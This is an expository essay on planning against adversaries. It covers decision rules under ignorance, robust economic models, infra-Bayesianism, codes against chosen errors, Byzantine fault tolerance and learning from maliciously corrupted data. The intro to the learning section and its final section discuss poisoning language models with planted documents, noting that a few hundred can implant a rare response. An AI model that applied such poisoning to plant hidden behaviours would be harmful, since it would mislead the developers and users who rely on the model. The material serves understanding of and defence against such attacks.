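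| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Laplace: highest average, with all states equally likely |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Wald: best worst case |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Hurwicz: best weighted average of an act's highest and lowest payoffs |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Savage: smallest maximum regret |

(Hurwicz's rule selects C if the weight on the highest payoff is more than a quarter.)

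Each rule also violates some reasonable-looking condition, and Milnor proved that no rule can satisfy all the conditions on his list. For example, splitting state 2 in the table into "state 2 with rain" and "state 2 without rain" should make no difference, but it raises C's average to 1.6 and A's only to 1.4, so someone following Laplace's rule switches from A to C. Adding the same bonus to every act within a state should make no difference either. But if every act yields 2 extra units in state 3 and 1 extra in state 4, A guarantees 2 and B still guarantees only 1, so someone following Wald's rule switches from B to A.

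Neither change affects Savage's rule, but its ranking of two acts can depend on which other acts are available. A and D tie when C is unavailable, but D wins when C is available, even though nobody following the rule would choose C. Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and compares it to a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have duck instead of chicken. Savage defended the rule as only a rule of thumb that isn't meant to identify the best act.

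### Guarantees without enemies

A worst-case rule can still be worth following for someone who is merely ignorant. The rule keeps the risk at 0.00207 without any assumption about how p arose, so the guarantee holds whether nature is indifferent or hostile. But ignorance does not justify sacrificing any amount, however large, for the guarantee, so Savage's defence of the rule is limited. He imagined a critic with a tip from his broker that some other act is better. Savage would reply that he can lose at most a certain small amount by the minimax act, while the critic's act could lose many times that. This is persuasive when the guaranteed maximum loss is small and the possible losses from other acts are large and not wildly improbable. Savage thought such cases common, because observations often cost little compared with what depends on them.

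People who disagree may also want a guarantee. In another of Savage's examples, Peter is certain that 55% of voters supported a measure, and Paul is certain that 55% opposed it. They must place a single joint bet on the result after seeing 1,001 ballots drawn at random. If they agree beforehand to bet with the majority of the sample, each believes the chance of losing is only about 0.0008, compared with one half for a coin flip. The worst case here is taken over the two people's opinions, not chosen by nature. Once the ballots are counted, one of them will probably wish he could break the agreement.

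### A malevolent agent in economics

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted worst-case planning for people who have a model of the economy but don't fully trust it. They drew on H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that plans for the most damaging disturbances, and collected their work in the book *Robustness* (2008). In their method, a decision-maker imagines a malevolent agent who replaces the model with a worse one, but who pays a penalty for moving far from the original. The decision-maker looks for the act that maximises

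min over q of { E_q[u] + θ Σ q log(q/p) },

where p is the trusted model, q is the agent's replacement, u is the utility that results from the act and θ sets the size of the penalty. The sum is the *relative entropy* of q with respect to p, which measures how quickly data would reveal the switch. The agent's best reply is to multiply the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to exp(−u/θ), so bad outcomes become more likely.

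A household might expect a bad year one time in ten and be 10 units of utility better off in a good year than in a bad one. The agent raises the chance of a bad year to about 23% if θ = 10 and to about 45% if θ = 5. If the household insures itself fully, both kinds of year are equally good, and the agent has no reason to change the odds.

Hansen and Sargent choose θ by asking how easily a statistician could tell the two models apart. If a statistician had 20 years of records and picked whichever chance, 10% or 23%, made them more likely, the choice would be wrong about 21% of the time, so the household can reasonably worry about 23%. If the choice were between 10% and 45%, the error rate would be only about 3%, so a household that prepares for 45% is guarding against a chance that its records would very probably have revealed. Nobody has to believe that the malevolent agent exists to use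 him to find where a plan is fragile. Hansen and Sargent have used doubts about which model is right to help explain why investors demand high returns for holding shares.

The economist Christopher Sims objected in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) that this kind of caution amounts to acting on a prior that nobody has inspected and that may make no sense. Beta(5, 5) has the same problem. Sims also warned that economists may guard against a narrow, convenient range of departures from their model while neglecting more important ones. The penalty can cause such neglect. If the trusted model gives an event zero probability, any replacement that allows the event has infinite relative entropy, so the malevolent agent can never use it. A household whose model left out bank failures would get no protection against them, however small θ was.

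### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on AI safety theory, proposed a more radical use of the worst case. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses describes the world correctly. A learner that is itself a small part of the world can't count on this, because the world may be too complicated for it to represent. In their theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis can therefore be a set of probability distributions, and the learner judges each plan by its worst expected result within the set. They call the imagined opponent who picks the distribution Murphy, after Murphy's law.

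This lets a learner use the regularities it can find without modeling everything else. Suppose that in the coin game the odd-numbered rounds come from the 70% coin, and the even-numbered rounds come from a process too complex for the guesser to describe. His hypothesis can specify a 70% chance of heads in the odd rounds and allow anything in the even ones. If he calls heads in the odd rounds and flips a fair coin to choose his call in the even ones, he wins 60 rounds in 100 on average, provided that the process has no access to his flips.

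After seeing new evidence, a planner who considers only the worst remaining possibility may abandon a plan that was best at the start, because he forgets what it would have gained him had events gone differently. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by attaching to each distribution a number that records the utility from the branches that did not occur.

The main objection to Wald's rule also applies to infra-Bayesianism, since Murphy is no more real than a hostile nature. Its defenders can answer that the pessimism applies only to what a hypothesis leaves open, and that a learner with several hypotheses can come to rely on the more specific ones as evidence supports them. But much then depends on which hypotheses the learner starts with. If its only hypothesis is that anything may happen in any round, it will make its calls by flipping a fair coin forever, even if every round comes from the 70%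 coin.

Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), a later extension of the theory, describes the world in terms of which computations are running in it, and requires that an agent never prefer fewer of them. If experiences are computations, such an agent could not regard any experience as worse than no experience, though many people think some are.

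## How much more do chosen errors cost than random ones in communication?

If one transmitted bit in ten arrives wrong, an opponent who chooses which bits to flip reduces the amount of information that can get through by about one-seventh to one-half, compared with random errors. If one bit in four arrives wrong, she can stop communication altogether, while random errors at the same rate would only slow it down. These figures assume that the opponent sees the whole transmission and that the sender and receiver share no secret. Most or all of the loss can be avoided if they share a secret key or the opponent sees less.

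Engineers measure a code by its *rate*, the number of message bits it carries per transmitted bit. In the model Shannon published in 1948, a channel flips each bit independently with probability p. The channel's *capacity* is the highest rate at which the receiver's mistakes can be made as rare as one likes. It equals 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Two years later his colleague Richard Hamming looked for codes that correct every pattern of up to a given number of errors. Such a code has to withstand an opponent who knows the code, sees all n transmitted bits and may flip any pn of them.

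Suppose a sender repeats each of 100 message bits five times, and the receiver takes the majority value in each group of five. If noise flips 10% of the transmitted bits at random, the receiver gets fewer than one message bit wrong on average. An opponent with the same 50 flips can reverse 16 message bits by flipping three copies of each. If the sender repeats each bit 101 times, random errors almost never make up a majority, but an opponent who flips 10% of the transmitted bits can still reverse 19 message bits.

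### Distance and typical errors

Better codes spread each message over the whole transmission. The string of bits that stands for a message is its *codeword*, and the *distance* between two codewords is the number of places where they differ.

Suppose two codewords of 1,000 bits differ in 200 places. An opponent who can flip 100 bits can flip half of those 200, which leaves the received string equally far from both codewords, so the receiver can only guess. Random noise at p = 0.1 also flips about 100 bits, but only about 20 of them fall in the 200 places where the codewords differ. The chance that 100 or more fall there is less than one in 10⁴⁴.

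Every pair of codewords must therefore differ in more than 2pn places to be safe from the opponent, because she will attack whichever pair is closest. A code can contain some close pairs if the errors are only random noise, because the error patterns that would make one codeword look like the other almost never occur.

Counting the typical error patterns gives Shannon's capacity. In 1,000 bits, noise that flips each bit with probability p = 0.1 usually produces one of roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ patterns, since H(0.1) is 0.469. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible received strings, and each codeword needs its own set of about 2⁴⁶⁹, so there is room for about 2⁵³¹ codewords, a rate of about 0.53. Shannon showed that codewords picked at random come close to this limit, because their sets hardly overlap.

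In the 1950s, Edgar Gilbert and Rom Varshamov found a rate that codes are guaranteed to achieve when an opponent chooses the errors. If we pick codewords one at a time, and after each choice cross out every string that differs from it in 200 or fewer places, each choice removes at most about 2⁷²² strings, so we can make at least 2²⁷⁸ choices. In general this gives a rate of 1 − H(2p), or about 0.28 here. *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* (Alrabiah and Guruswami, 2026) reports that this is still the best guarantee known for long binary codes.

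The opponent can stop communication at p = 0.25 because the codewords in a large code cannot all be far apart. In any one position, at most about half of all pairs of codewords can differ, which happens when half the codewords have a 1 there. The average distance is therefore at most about n/2, so some pair is at least that close, and the opponent can reach the midpoint between them with about n/4 flips. If she may flip 26% of the bits, the sender can choose among at most about 25 messages, however long the transmission. The random channel still carries 0.19 bits per symbol at p = 0.25, and its capacity reaches zero only at p = 0.5.

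### The unknown cost at 10%

Nobody knows the highest rate possible against the opponent at p = 0.1. In 1977, McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch proved that it can't exceed about 0.461, and this limit stood for almost 50 years.

Two proofs lowered this limit in August 2026. One appeared in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which credits the mathematical arguments to an unreleased AI model. The other, by Alrabiah and Guruswami, uses Shannon's theory to prove a limit in Hamming's. If every code with a given distance also works on some random channel, no such code can have a rate above that channel's capacity. With ordinary channels this argument yields only an older, weaker limit, so they used channels whose outputs are quantum states, though the codes still consist of ordinary strings of bits.

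Barg (2026), in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, showed that the two proofs share an idea, although they look unrelated, and that one of their main bounds is identical. A standard older proof attaches a vector to each codeword and counts how many such vectors fit into a space, while the new proofs attach a subspace to each codeword.

In *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds*, Gay, Jeronimo and Liu (2026) improved OpenAI's limit at p = 0.1 slightly, lowering it from about 0.4597 to about 0.4587. They calculated both values numerically, and the fourth decimal is not certified.

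At rate one half, random errors are tolerable up to p = 0.11, while the Gilbert–Varshamov guarantee covers chosen errors in only 5.5% of the codeword. *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2 − 1/π* (2026) shows that, at this rate, the method behind the 1977 limit can rule out distances above about 18.2% of the codeword length, but no smaller ones. The method therefore rules out correcting chosen errors in more than about 9.1% of the codeword. Proving a lower limit at this rate will require a different method.

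*A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes* (Yuan and Zhu, 2026) raises the lower bound on how many codewords a linear code can have by a factor proportional to the codeword length, n. In a linear code, adding two codewords bit by bit always gives another codeword. Even a factor of 1,000 adds only about ten message bits, and the effect on the rate vanishes as codewords get longer.

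The Gilbert–Varshamov guarantee may be the best possible, at least for linear codes. A code with distance d corrects every pattern of fewer than d/2 errors, and Alrabiah and Guruswami ask whether every linear code can also correct nearly d random errors with high probability. If so, a linear code that withstands a fraction p of chosen errors would also work on a random channel with error rate close to 2p. Its rate could then be no more than 1 − H(2p), which is the rate Gilbert–Varshamov guarantees.

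### What the opponent can see

So far, the opponent has seen the whole codeword before flipping any bits. That is realistic for someone tampering with a stored file, but a radio jammer has to act while the signal is passing and may not be able to read it. The table gives the highest possible rate for three kinds of opponent. In the last column, the exact rate is unknown below p = 0.25, so the entries for those values are the Gilbert–Varshamov guarantee and the upper limit calculated by Gay and colleagues.

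| Fraction of bits flipped | Random errors, or an opponent who can't see the codeword | Opponent who sees each bit as it passes | Opponent who sees the whole codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.531 to 0.693 |
| 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.527 | 0.278 to 0.459 |
| 0.15 | 0.390 | 0.352 | 0.119 to 0.248 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.176 | 0.029 to 0.081 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |

An opponent who can't see the codeword does no more damage than random noise, even if she knows the code and the message. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, point out that this depends on the sender making random choices. If each message had only one codeword, an opponent who knew the message would also know the codeword. The sender therefore has several codewords for each message and picks one by private coin flips, which the receiver doesn't need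 to know. This is a mixed strategy, like the guesser's in the coin game. Earlier researchers had proved that such codes exist, and Guruswami and Smith built the first with efficient encoding and decoding.

These codes are also useful when there is no opponent. Guruswami and Smith note that some codes that reach Shannon's capacity against independent errors fail badly when errors come in bursts. A code that works for any error pattern chosen without seeing the codeword also handles bursts.

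For an opponent who sees each bit as it passes, Chen, Jaggi and Langberg (2014), in *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels*, proved that the capacity for p up to 1/4 is

C = min over s from 0 to p of α[1 − H(s/α)], where α = 1 − 4(p − s).

The formula corresponds to an attack in two stages. During the first αn bits, the opponent flips sn bits at random, so the receiver can't tell which of several messages was sent. She then picks the codeword of another message that he still considers possible. In the remaining 4(p − s)n bits, she flips half the bits where this codeword differs from the true one. The two differ in about half of these places, so she needs about (p − s)n flips, which is the number she has left.

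When p is below about 0.08, her best plan is to flip bits at random throughout, so she gains nothing from watching. Above that figure, the capacity falls in a straight line to zero at p = 0.25. Chen and colleagues also report that the capacity goes back to 1 − H(p) if she sees each bit only after a delay, even a tiny fixed fraction of the transmission, so to do more harm than noise she has to know a bit's value when she decides whether to flip it.

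An adversary who sees only part of the transmission can also do no more damage than random noise. *Channel Capacity for Adversaries with Computationally Bounded Observations* (2022) reports this for an adversary who may choose which bits to read, as long as the fraction she reads is below 1 − H(p). At p = 0.1, she could read up to 53% of the codeword without reducing the capacity. If the rate is close to capacity, a great many codewords match the bits she has read, so she can't tell which positions to attack.

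The sender also gains from seeing more. If he learns without error what the receiver has received so far and can adjust the rest of the transmission, communication remains possible until the opponent can flip a third of the bits instead of a quarter, according to *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback* (2025). Below about 19%, chosen errors reduce the achievable communication rate no more than random ones do.

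The extra loss from chosen errors also depends on the size of the symbols. If each symbol can take very many values, as when a sender transmits long blocks of bits as units, the capacity is close to 1 − p for random errors and 1 − 2p for chosen ones. At p = 0.1, an opponent who chooses the errors reduces capacity from about 0.9 to 0.8, a much smaller loss than she may be able to cause with single bits.

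### Secret keys and short lists

A secret key can turn chosen errors into random ones, even if the opponent sees the whole transmission. The sender uses a code designed for random errors, shuffles the bits into a secret order and flips a secret random selection of them. The result looks random to the opponent. Whichever 100 bits she attacks, the errors end up in random places when the receiver undoes the shuffle, so the rate returns to about 0.53.

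This key is longer than the message. Specifying a random order for 1,000 bits takes about 8,500 bits, and specifying which ones to flip takes another 1,000. A much shorter key is enough if the receiver first narrows the message down to a few candidates.

Peter Elias and John Wozencraft introduced this approach, called *list decoding*, in the 1950s. The receiver lists every codeword within pn flips of the received string. To see why the list can be short, suppose the codewords are random and the rate is 1 − H(p) − ε. The average number of codewords that close to any given string is 2^(−εn), so the chance of finding L of them there is at most about 2^(−εLn). The opponent might produce any of 2ⁿ strings, so once L is greater than 1/ε, it is very unlikely that any string has L codewords nearby. At p = 0.1 and a rate of 0.5, ε is 0.031, so the list has at most 32 entries.

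The receiver then uses the key to identify the right entry. The sender adds a 64-bit tag to the message, calculated from the message and the key, and the receiver checks each candidate's tag. With a standard tagging scheme and 128 fresh secret bits for each message, the chance that any wrong candidate passes is less than one in 10¹⁶. The tag takes up 64 of the 500 message bits in this example, but it would be a negligible part of a longer message. *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors* (2009) describes this combination of lists and tags.

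If the opponent's computing power is limited, the sender and receiver don't need to share a secret. The sender can sign each message with a private key before encoding it, and the receiver can discard every candidate without a valid signature. To fool him, the opponent would have to get a forged signature onto the list, and she shouldn't have enough computing power to forge one.

These schemes are impractical because random codes of this length are impossible to search in practice. Guruswami and Smith called it a major open question how to construct binary codes that approach the limit and allow fast list decoding against any opponent. They found codes that work if the opponent can't do more than a fixed amount of computation. That assumption is riskier for a determined enemy than for natural processes, which they describe as changeable but not computationally intensive.

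### A jammer who imitates the sender

An opponent who can't see the codeword may still stop all communication if she can add a signal of her own. Suppose the sender and a jammer each transmit a 0 or a 1, and the receiver learns only the sum. If the jammer always sends 0, the channel carries one bit per symbol. If she chooses each bit by a fair coin flip, half the sums are 1, from which the receiver learns nothing, and the rest are 0 or 2, which reveal the sender's bit, so the capacity falls to half a bit per symbol.

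A jammer who knows the code can do more damage by sending the codeword for a message of her own. If the receiver gets 0121, the sender may have sent 0110 and the jammer 0011, or the other way round. Neither a better code nor endless repetition helps, because she can use the same code and repeat her message just as often, so the capacity is zero. This is a bluff in Wiener's sense, and it is more damaging than the strongest noise she could make.

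This is an example of an *arbitrarily varying channel*, in which an opponent sets the state of the channel for each symbol. David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and Aram Thomasian introduced such channels around 1960. Let W(y|x, s) be the probability that the receiver gets y when the sender transmits x and the jammer chooses s. The channel is *symmetrizable* if the jammer has some rule U, which turns each symbol of a fake codeword into a random choice of s, such that

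Σₛ U(s|x′) W(y|x, s) = Σₛ U(s|x) W(y|x′, s) for all x, x′ and y.

The left side gives the probability of each output when the sender transmits x and the jammer imitates x′, and the right side gives it with the roles exchanged. If the two sides are always equal, the receiver cannot tell from the output which symbol came from the sender and which from the jammer. In the example, U copies the symbol, and the equation holds because x + x′ = x′ + x.

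*Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime* (2026) reviews two results on fixed, publicly known codes. Rudolf Ahlswede proved that the capacity with such a code is either zero or all that the sender and receiver could achieve by choosing their code with a secret key. Imre Csiszár and Prakash Narayan proved that the capacity is zero exactly when the channel is symmetrizable. In the example, a key therefore raises the capacity by half a bit per symbol, because a jammer who doesn't know which code the sender is using can't imitate him.

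Letting the receiver name a list of messages instead of just one also restores the half bit. *On the Deterministic Code Capacity Region of an Arbitrarily Varying Multiple-Access Channel* (2010) explains that the capacity with a list of fixed size is again either zero or its full value, depending on how many codewords the jammer can make look alike. Here she can make only two look alike, so a receiver who may name two messages loses no capacity to imitation, though he still has to find out which of them is genuine.

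Limiting the jammer's power can help too. *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) compares her power with the minimum needed to imitate a codeword. If sending a 1 takes energy and half the bits in each codeword are 1s, a jammer who has enough power to send 1s only 40% of the time can't imitate any of them. The bit-flipping opponent who can't see the codeword faces a similar limit. She doesn't know where the true codeword differs from a false one, so she would have to flip about half the bits to make the two indistinguishable.

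The receiver may also settle for detecting that someone has interfered. *Authentication over Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Adversaries* (2026) studies receivers who may reject a transmission instead of decoding it. Rejection protects them from false messages, but a jammer who only wants to prevent communication succeeds each time they reject a transmission.

### Machines that lie

Designers of computer networks face a similar problem when one of the computers may send false messages. A bank might keep copies of its accounts on several machines so that the service survives if up to f of them fail. It commonly needs 2f + 1 machines if they fail by crashing, and 3f + 1 if they may send false messages.

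These numbers apply when the network can delay messages for an unknown time, though the service makes progress only if messages eventually arrive promptly. With n machines, no one can safely wait for more than n − f replies, because the other f machines may have crashed. A payment therefore counts as complete once n − f machines have recorded it, and a customer who later asks for the balance also relies on n − f replies. The two groups share at least n − 2f machines. If machines only crash, one shared machine is enough to report the payment, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If f machines may send false replies, the groups must share at least f + 1 machines to be sure of including a correct one, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

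Suppose a bank has three machines, A, B and C, and B deliberately gives false answers. A and B record a payment, but the message to C is delayed. The customer then checks the balance with B and C. B gives the old balance despite having recorded the payment, and C gives it because the message hasn't arrived. Signatures don't help, because B can send a genuine signed record from before the payment.

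*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that liars also make agreement harder when every message arrives within a known time. Lamport writes that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story about an army, and engineers now call faults of this kind *Byzantine*.

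In the story, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what he said. One of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must act alike, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey him.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must obey the loyal commander and attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders the first to attack and the second to retreat. The second honestly reports an order to retreat. The first has heard the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, the second must obey the order he received and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do different things, and no rule can prevent this. As on a symmetrizable channel, the liar can send exactly what an honest participant would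 have sent.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If one lieutenant is a traitor, the commander's order still gets two of the three votes. If the commander is the traitor, the loyal lieutenants all have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

Signatures solve the problem with three generals. A treacherous lieutenant can't forge a loyal commander's signature on an order to retreat. If a treacherous commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can discover this by comparing them, and both can then retreat by prior agreement. But they must know how long a message can take. Otherwise, a lieutenant who hears nothing from the other can't tell whether the other is a traitor or his messenger is late.

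The table gives the smallest number of machines that keeps a service both running and correct.

| Timing of messages | f machines crash | f machines lie, without signatures | f machines lie, with signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always within a known time | f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Delays of unknown length, eventually prompt | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

If messages are signed and their timing is known, loyal generals can agree on an order despite any number of traitors. A service still needs 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f that give false answers, because its customers accept the majority answer.

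All these numbers depend on the assumption that no more than f machines fail, which is easier to justify for accidents than for attacks. If each of four machines has a 1% chance of failing independently, two or more will fail only about once in 1,700 cases. But if all four run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can take over all of them. The extra machines give the bank much protection against attack only if they differ enough that a method of breaking into one doesn't work on the others.

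## How much bad data can a learner tolerate?

A learner with enough data can overcome random errors in nearly half of its labels. If an opponent chooses the errors, the share of bad data the learner can tolerate is only about as large as the error rate it will accept in its conclusions, and more data does not raise that limit. An opponent who only wants to plant one rare response, and doesn't care about the learner's general accuracy, may need much less bad data. In experiments with language models, a few hundred planted documents were enough, however much clean text surrounded them.

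Learners have a harder task than the receiver of a coded message. A sender can choose codewords different enough to be recognized despite errors, but nobody designs the world's data that way.

### Labels flipped at random

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagine a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. He searches every traveller during his training, then settles on a rule based on what he can see. He wants to be 98% sure of finding a rule that is wrong about no more than 20% of travellers.

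Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is exactly right. If every search gives the correct answer, the learner can discard a rule as soon as it makes a mistake. A rule that is wrong 20% of the time survives each search with probability 0.8, so 55 searches are enough to remove all such rules with the desired confidence.

This method fails if even one search gives the wrong answer, because he may then discard the right rule. Angluin and Laird's official instead keeps the rule that disagrees with the fewest records. If a share r of the labels is wrong at random, a rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travellers disagrees with the records at a rate of

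d(1 − r) + (1 − d)r = r + d(1 − 2r).

The right rule has d = 0 and disagrees at rate r. Every other rule disagrees more often, provided r is below one half. With 30% of labels wrong, the right rule disagrees with 30% of the records, and a rule that is wrong about 20% of travellers disagrees with 38%. With 45% wrong, the figures are 45% and 47%, so the official needs many more records to see the difference. Angluin and Laird's argument shows that

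2 ln(2N/δ) / [e(1 − 2r)]²

records are enough, where N is the number of rules, e is the error he will accept and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. This is about 3,600 records when r is 30% and about 57,600 when it is 45%. At 50% the labels contain no information, and no number is enough.

The official doesn't have to know r in advance, because he can estimate it from the lowest disagreement rate among his rules. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general, even for rules that only list features a smuggler must have. For some families of rules, including these lists, they avoided the search by testing each condition separately.

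Their result also requires every label to have the same chance of being wrong. Their example has two kinds of case, both positive under the true rule. The first kind makes up 10% of cases and has 60% of its labels wrong, while the second makes up 90% and has 48% wrong. The true rule disagrees with the 49.2% of labels that are wrong, but a rule that wrongly excludes the first kind disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner picks it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) accordingly reserves the word "benign" for noise that affects all examples in the same way. The errors in the example don't depend on the learner's method, but they mislead the learner because they are concentrated on a rare kind of case, and an opponent can concentrate them there on purpose.

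### Examples chosen by an opponent

In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of learning in which an opponent supplies a share r of the examples. The opponent knows the true rule and everything the learner has done so far, and can make up both the examples and their labels. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) proved that for almost any family of rules, a learner can't guarantee an error rate below e if r is at least e/(1 + e).

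Their proof gives the opponent a way to make two different truths produce the same data. Suppose the customs official keeps one file of smugglers and another of honest travellers. Everyone with a false-bottomed suitcase is a smuggler, and everyone without luggage is honest. He also knows that smugglers use trunks of one colour, red or blue, and that honest travellers use the other. His files look like this:

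| Traveller | Smugglers' file | Honest file |
|---|---|---|
| False-bottomed suitcase | 900 | 0 |
| Red trunk | 100 | 100 |
| Blue trunk | 100 | 100 |
| No luggage | 0 | 900 |

If smugglers use red trunks, the opponent plants 100 blue trunks in the smugglers' file and 100 red ones in the honest file. If they use blue trunks, she does the reverse. The files are the same either way, so the official can only guess. If he wrongly decides that red trunks are innocent, he misses 10% of the real smugglers, and if he wrongly decides that they are suspicious, he accuses 10% of honest travellers. She has planted 100 of the 1,100 records in each file, which is 1/11, or e/(1 + e) when e is 10%. If each file held a million records, she could plant the same share and keep the proportions the same.

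If a clerk had misfiled one record in 11 at random, about ten in 11 records of red trunks would still be in the right file, and the official could go by the majority. The opponent wins with the same number of errors because she puts them all in the records about trunks. Half of those records are then false, and at that rate the labels give a learner no information.

A learner that wants to be right 99% of the time must keep planted examples below about 1% of the data, whereas it could reach the same accuracy with 30% of labels wrong at random if it had enough examples. Kearns and Li also showed that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples works if the planted share is below a quarter of the allowed error rate. For an allowed error of 10%, this method is therefore safe below 2.5%, and no method can guarantee that accuracy once the planted share reaches 9.1%.

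The official can do better by tossing a coin whenever he sees a trunk. He then misses 5% of smugglers and accuses 5% of honest travellers, whichever colour the smugglers use. Kearns and Li state that their results also cover rules that toss coins, but this result doesn't, since the coin meets the 10% target in both cases. To defeat the coin toss, the opponent has to make 20% of genuine cases ambiguous, which requires one-sixth of all cases to be planted. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes a strategy that tolerates any planted share below 2e/(1 + 2e), or one-sixth here, when any set of cases might be the positive ones.

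A learner that sees only one kind of example tolerates much less bad data. Suppose the official has only the smugglers' file, and his rules list which of 21 features a smuggler must have. Kearns and Li's limit for such rules is e/20, or 0.5% for an error e of 10%. The same limit applies to random mislabelling, because random mislabelling could produce the same bad data as the opponent in this proof. A learner therefore needs examples of both kinds to tolerate random errors at rates near one half.

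### Estimating an average

An opponent who can plant numbers can do even more damage to an average. The average of 1,000 readings from a normal (bell-shaped) population with a standard deviation of 1 typically misses the true centre by about 0.03. If an opponent replaces one reading with the value 1,000, the average moves by about 1, and she can move it as far as she likes by planting a larger number. The median, the middle reading in order of size, would hardly move, because a planted value counts only as one more reading on the high side.

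In 1964 the Swiss statistician Peter Huber proposed a model of such *contamination*, the replacement of a fraction of the data by values that don't come from the distribution under study. Each reading comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution under study, Q may be anything at all, and ε is the contaminated fraction. If an opponent puts 5% of the data at one extreme, the median settles where 0.95 of the genuine distribution's weight below it equals one half. It therefore lies at the point with 52.6% of genuine readings below it, which is 0.066 above the centre.

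More data does not reduce this shift. With 1,000 readings, the median's random error is about 0.04, so an analyst might not notice a shift of 0.066. With a million readings, the random error falls to about 0.001, but the shift is still 0.066.

No other estimate has a smaller worst-case shift, for the same reason that the official couldn't settle the colour of the trunks. Two normal populations with centres 0.132 apart overlap so much that an opponent who controls 5% of the data can fill in the differences, making the two mixtures of genuine and planted data identical. An analyst who sees the mixture can't tell which population is genuine, and any single estimate is at least 0.066 from one of the two centres.

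When the data are clean, the median needs about 57% more readings than the average to be equally accurate. Huber's compromise keeps readings near the estimate as they are and pulls distant ones in to a fixed distance from it. The table shows this clipped average with a distance of 1.4, which suits contamination of about 5%.

| Estimate | Typical error with 1,000 clean readings | Shift if 5% are planted at one extreme |
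|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.032 | unlimited |
| Clipped average | 0.032 | 0.088 |
| Median | 0.040 | 0.066 |

The clipped average needs only about 5% more clean readings than the ordinary average to be as accurate. That is a small sacrifice for protection compared with the guesser's, who gave up 20 rounds in 100 by using a fair coin.

Huber's opponent chooses the planted values but not which readings they replace. If she could also pick the readings after seeing the data, she could replace the lowest 5% with very high values. The median would then move to the point with 55% of the original readings below it, a shift of about 0.126, which is nearly twice the shift she can cause without that choice.

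### Many measurements at once

Protecting an estimate from bad data becomes harder when each record contains many measurements. Suppose each record has 10,000 measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst could take the median of each measurement separately, but the opponent can shift each median by 0.066. The combined distance from the true centre is then 0.066 × √10,000, or 6.6.

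In many dimensions, a planted record can look ordinary, so discarding outliers doesn't solve this. A genuine record lies about 100 units from the centre, because small deviations in 10,000 measurements add up. If the opponent moves a record 10 units in one direction, its distance from the centre increases by only about 0.5, and genuine distances vary by more than that. The same 10-unit move would be obvious if each record were a single measurement. By doing this to 5% of the records, she can shift the average by 0.5 without any single record standing out.

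Statisticians had long known of estimates whose error does not grow with the number of measurements, but computing them took too long to be practical. In 2016, Ilias Diakonikolas and five colleagues found a fast method, as did a second group, Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala. Both groups used the fact that an opponent can't move an average far without increasing the variance in the direction of the shift.

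In the example, the planted records raise the variance in their direction from 1 to about 5.75. A computer can quickly find the direction in which a set of records varies most. If the variance there is too high, Diakonikolas and his colleagues' method removes records far out in that direction, which are more likely to be planted than genuine, and repeats the check. It stops when no direction has too high a variance.

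The analyst needs to know roughly how much genuine data vary and needs many more records than measurements per record. With a million clean records, chance alone would raise the largest variance in any direction to about 1.21. If the largest variance in contaminated data were also no more than 1.21, the planted records could have shifted the average by only about 0.15. With 10,000 clean records, chance would produce variances of up to about 4, which could hide a much larger shift.

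### Planted documents in language models

Language models learn to predict text, much of it from web pages that anyone can write. Researchers who studied planted text used to assume that an opponent controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that share could be 260 million *tokens*, or pieces of words. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to attack, because developers train them on more text and the opponent would have to plant more.

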